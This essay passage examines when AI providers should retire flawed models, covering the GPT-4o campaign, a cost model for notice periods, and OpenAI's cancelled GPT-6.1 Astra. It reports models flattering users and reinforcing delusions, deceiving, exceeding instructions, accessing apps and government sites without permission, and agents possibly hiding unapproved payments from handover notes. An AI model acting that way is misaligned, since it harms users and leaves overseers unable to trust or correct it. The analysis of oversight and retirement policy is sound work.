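### Was the campaign part of the problem?

On November 6, 2025, the day the seven lawsuits began, the OpenAI researcher known as roon wrote that he hoped GPT-4o would "die soon." Roon is a pseudonym, but a 2026 open letter that required signers to prove where they worked lists him as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. He later deleted the post, but VentureBeat reports that he stood by his reasoning.

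Roon argued that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned", meaning that it fell too far short of how a safe assistant should behave. OpenAI had trained it partly on people's ratings of its answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. He thought this made the model prone to flattering users, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing delusions, all of which can feel like care. People who felt cared for used the model more and then fought to keep it. He saw their campaign as evidence of the flaw, because the model had influenced its users in a way that made it harder to retire.

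The claim about flattery has good support, since OpenAI itself had to undo an update because of it. Wu's study of #keep4o posts also somewhat supports the claim about retirement. About 21% of the posts that made a demand objected to changes in how the model behaved, including safety restrictions and the sending of messages to other models. So some campaigners opposed milder remedies for a flaw as well as the model's removal.

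But people can value a product for good reasons, and calling their loyalty a symptom dismisses those reasons without examining them. Wu found 3,563 posts that objected to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional, or to similar attacks on their legitimacy. In 38% of these posts, people also defended their attachment, giving trust or a continuing relationship as a reason to keep the model. Wu adds that users know how a change affects real work and conversations, which a company's tests often miss. A company that treats complaints as symptoms loses that information.

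The campaign for GPT-4o is weaker evidence that the model was flawed than roon suggests. It would show a flaw only if flawed models attract such loyalty more often than good ones do. Many users also loved Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic considered its most aligned model at release. Treating every defense of a model as evidence against it would also mean that nothing its users say could count in its favor.

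But a model can be unsafe even when people have good reasons for liking it. Only tests of its answers and data on what happens to its users can show whether it is safe.

### What does each day of waiting cost?

Suppose a provider discovers a flaw in a model and can either remove the model today or wait D days. If N people use the model and the flaw does an expected harm of h to each of them per day, waiting does an expected harm of D × N × h. Removing the model today does a harm of C, from the one-time disruption that people would have avoided with notice. Immediate removal does less harm if D × N × h is greater than C.

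The value of h depends on what people would use instead. If the replacement is just as harmful, h is zero and removing the old model does not reduce harm.

Suppose a model has 350,000 users, and losing it without notice costs each of them $20 in time and trouble, so the total cost, C, is $7 million. The flaw's only harm is an occasional death, each of which the provider counts as a $10 million loss. The provider is considering giving six months' notice, or 183 days.

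| Deaths the flaw causes per year | Expected deaths in six months | Cost of waiting six months | How long the provider could wait before the cost reached $7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10 million users | 0.02 | $0.2 million | 20 years |
| 1 per million users | 0.2 | $1.8 million | 2 years |
| 1 per 100,000 users | 1.8 | $18 million | 73 days |
| 1 per 10,000 users | 18 | $175 million | 7 days |

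Six months' notice costs a quarter as much as immediate removal at one death per million users a year, but two and a half times as much at one per 100,000. The provider chooses D and can count N from its own records. Even outsiders' estimates of how many people still used GPT-4o differ only by a factor of eight. The values of h in the table differ by a factor of a thousand, and it would be hard to rule out any of them with the evidence available about GPT-4o.

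Counting suicides would narrow the range only a little. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 25 of the 350,000 users would die by suicide in six months even if the model were harmless, and chance alone could easily make that 20 or 30, so nobody would notice two more. Eighteen more would probably stand out, but only if someone was tracking the users, and even then those users might have been at higher risk before they started using the model.

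Lawsuits may not resolve the question either. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* points out that companies settle many of them to keep their names out of headlines about suicide. It also warns that people have blamed suicides on one new technology after another, including social media, while knowing little about what causes them.

C is less certain than it looks in the example, because losing a model abruptly might also push someone into a crisis. If immediate removal caused one death, C would rise to $17 million. At one death per 100,000 users a year, giving six months' notice would then cost about the same as removing the model today.

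A provider can also reduce h while it waits, for example by sending messages from people in crisis to a safer model. If that halved h, the provider could wait twice as long for the same total harm. This is worth doing, but a twofold change does little to settle a question whose possible answers span a thousandfold range.

### Has OpenAI ever cut notice short for safety?

OpenAI allows itself to give less notice than usual for safety or compliance reasons, but it doesn't cite that exception for any of the upcoming retirements on its public list. The closest candidates are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because OpenAI gave their API customers three months' notice instead of six and didn't explain why.

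OpenAI gave customers 88 days' notice before retiring GPT-5.5-cyber-preview, a model built for cybersecurity, though it could have given as little as two weeks because the model was a preview. It told customers to move to the most capable cyber model they had access to. OpenAI gave "limited usage" as its reason for removing o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT.

OpenAI may still have found serious flaws in models it was selling. It may have fixed them with filters or updates, which don't appear on a list of retirements, or used the exception without saying so. Either way, customers have no public example to show how much warning they would get, what OpenAI would tell them or whether a replacement would be ready.

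### Why was GPT-6.1 Astra cheaper to stop?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI had found high levels of deception in the model. The model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them first.

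These flaws were closely related to the model's appeal. Gangwar writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that observers expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had become more persistent but that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behavior, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission.

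The cancellation cost OpenAI some of the money it had spent on training and whatever it would have earned from the model. But no customer had written prompts for GPT-6.1 Astra, put it through a regulator's approval process or spent a year confiding in it, and no cloud company was selling it. People who wanted a more capable assistant still had GPT-6 Astra while they waited, and by November ChatGPT subscribers had GPT-6.2.

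OpenAI could therefore act without a good estimate of h. When C is close to zero, even a small expected harm is enough reason to stop, unless the benefits of the new model are very large. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. He still thought the decision was right, and asked why anyone would treat an AI agent differently from a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

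Canceling a release helps only if testing finds the flaw in time. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance program at Oxford, warned in the same collection that tests can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. He added that training a model to do better on the test it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. A later model could therefore pass OpenAI's tests and still have some version of the flaw when people begin to depend on it.

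Barez also objected to leaving such decisions to the company alone. OpenAI had to weigh its own lost revenue against other people's safety, and this time it chose safety. It would have had more to lose after the launch, with paying customers already using the model.

### When the model holds people's accounts

GPT-6.1 Astra's flaws would be especially dangerous in a personal agent such as OpenAI's Dots or Meta's Muse. These agents hold accounts and act for millions of people, so a model that exceeds its instructions can do damage before the agent's owner has read any of its output.

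Waiting to retire a flawed model becomes more harmful when many agents run on it. Suppose that 10 million agents each take 20 actions a day, and a flaw makes one action in a million harmful, such as a payment the owner never approved. That is 200 harmful actions a day, or about 36,600 in six months. A count of users would miss some of the victims, such as someone who never chose to use the agent but whose private message it forwards to a stranger.

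The harm may also come in bursts. Baronchelli warns that agents working in groups can amplify one another's failures, and he cites coordinated activity by OpenAI agents against Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. A provider that measured low average harm over several quiet weeks could badly underestimate how much harm another week of waiting could do.

Stopping also becomes more disruptive. A chatbot that shuts down mid-conversation leaves an unfinished answer, but an agent might have booked a flight and not the hotel. Its owner may no longer remember which bills it was paying. The provider would have to tell millions of people what their agents had done and what was left for them to do themselves.

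A well-behaved agent could write that handover note itself, but one with GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to deceive might leave out the payment it shouldn't have made. The provider therefore needs to record every action the agent takes in a log the model can't alter, and to start doing so long before it finds a flaw.

Moving everyone to another model automatically, as Google and Microsoft do with some API customers, would keep the agents working. But it would also give a different model access to people's email and bank accounts without asking them. It would be safer to freeze all actions, show each owner the unfinished tasks and let them decide whether the new model should take over. Some people would miss deadlines in the meantime, so the provider would need staff to handle urgent cases.

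Agents therefore increase the harm from both sudden shutdowns and delays, and which increases more depends on the flaw. A sudden shutdown would probably do more harm than a few weeks' delay if an agent's messages are merely too flattering, but even a day's delay may be too long if it makes payments that nobody approved.

### What would a severe flaw require?

A six-month notice period lets customers keep using the old model while they test a new one. If the old model is dangerous, the provider has to restrict it first, and customers have to test the new one afterwards.

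The provider also has to decide before it knows h. In the hypothetical example, it could investigate for about a week, even at the highest death rate, before waiting became more harmful than immediate removal. If an agent were emptying bank accounts, the provider might have only hours. It should therefore decide in advance, rather than while customers are calling to complain, what evidence would make it restrict a model and who can give the order.

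The order to pull the model also has to reach the other companies that serve it, so the developer needs to agree on emergency terms with them beforehand. Even then, the developer could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

Regulated customers could face months of disruption. If its model were pulled without notice, the hypothetical medical device company described earlier would have no product to offer for 180 days, or 75 if regulators had approved a plan for the change.

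The provider could spare some of these customers by withdrawing the model only where the flaw does harm. A model that encourages lonely people's delusions may be safe for sorting invoices. Its developer could remove it from the chat app the same day and give businesses with harmless uses several months to move, as long as it checked what those uses were. GPT-4o's retirement had a similar result, because OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT eleven months before its last API shutdown date, although the company didn't present this as a safety measure. The same approach would be a mistake for a model that deceives people, because it could also deceive the businesses that use it to sort invoices.
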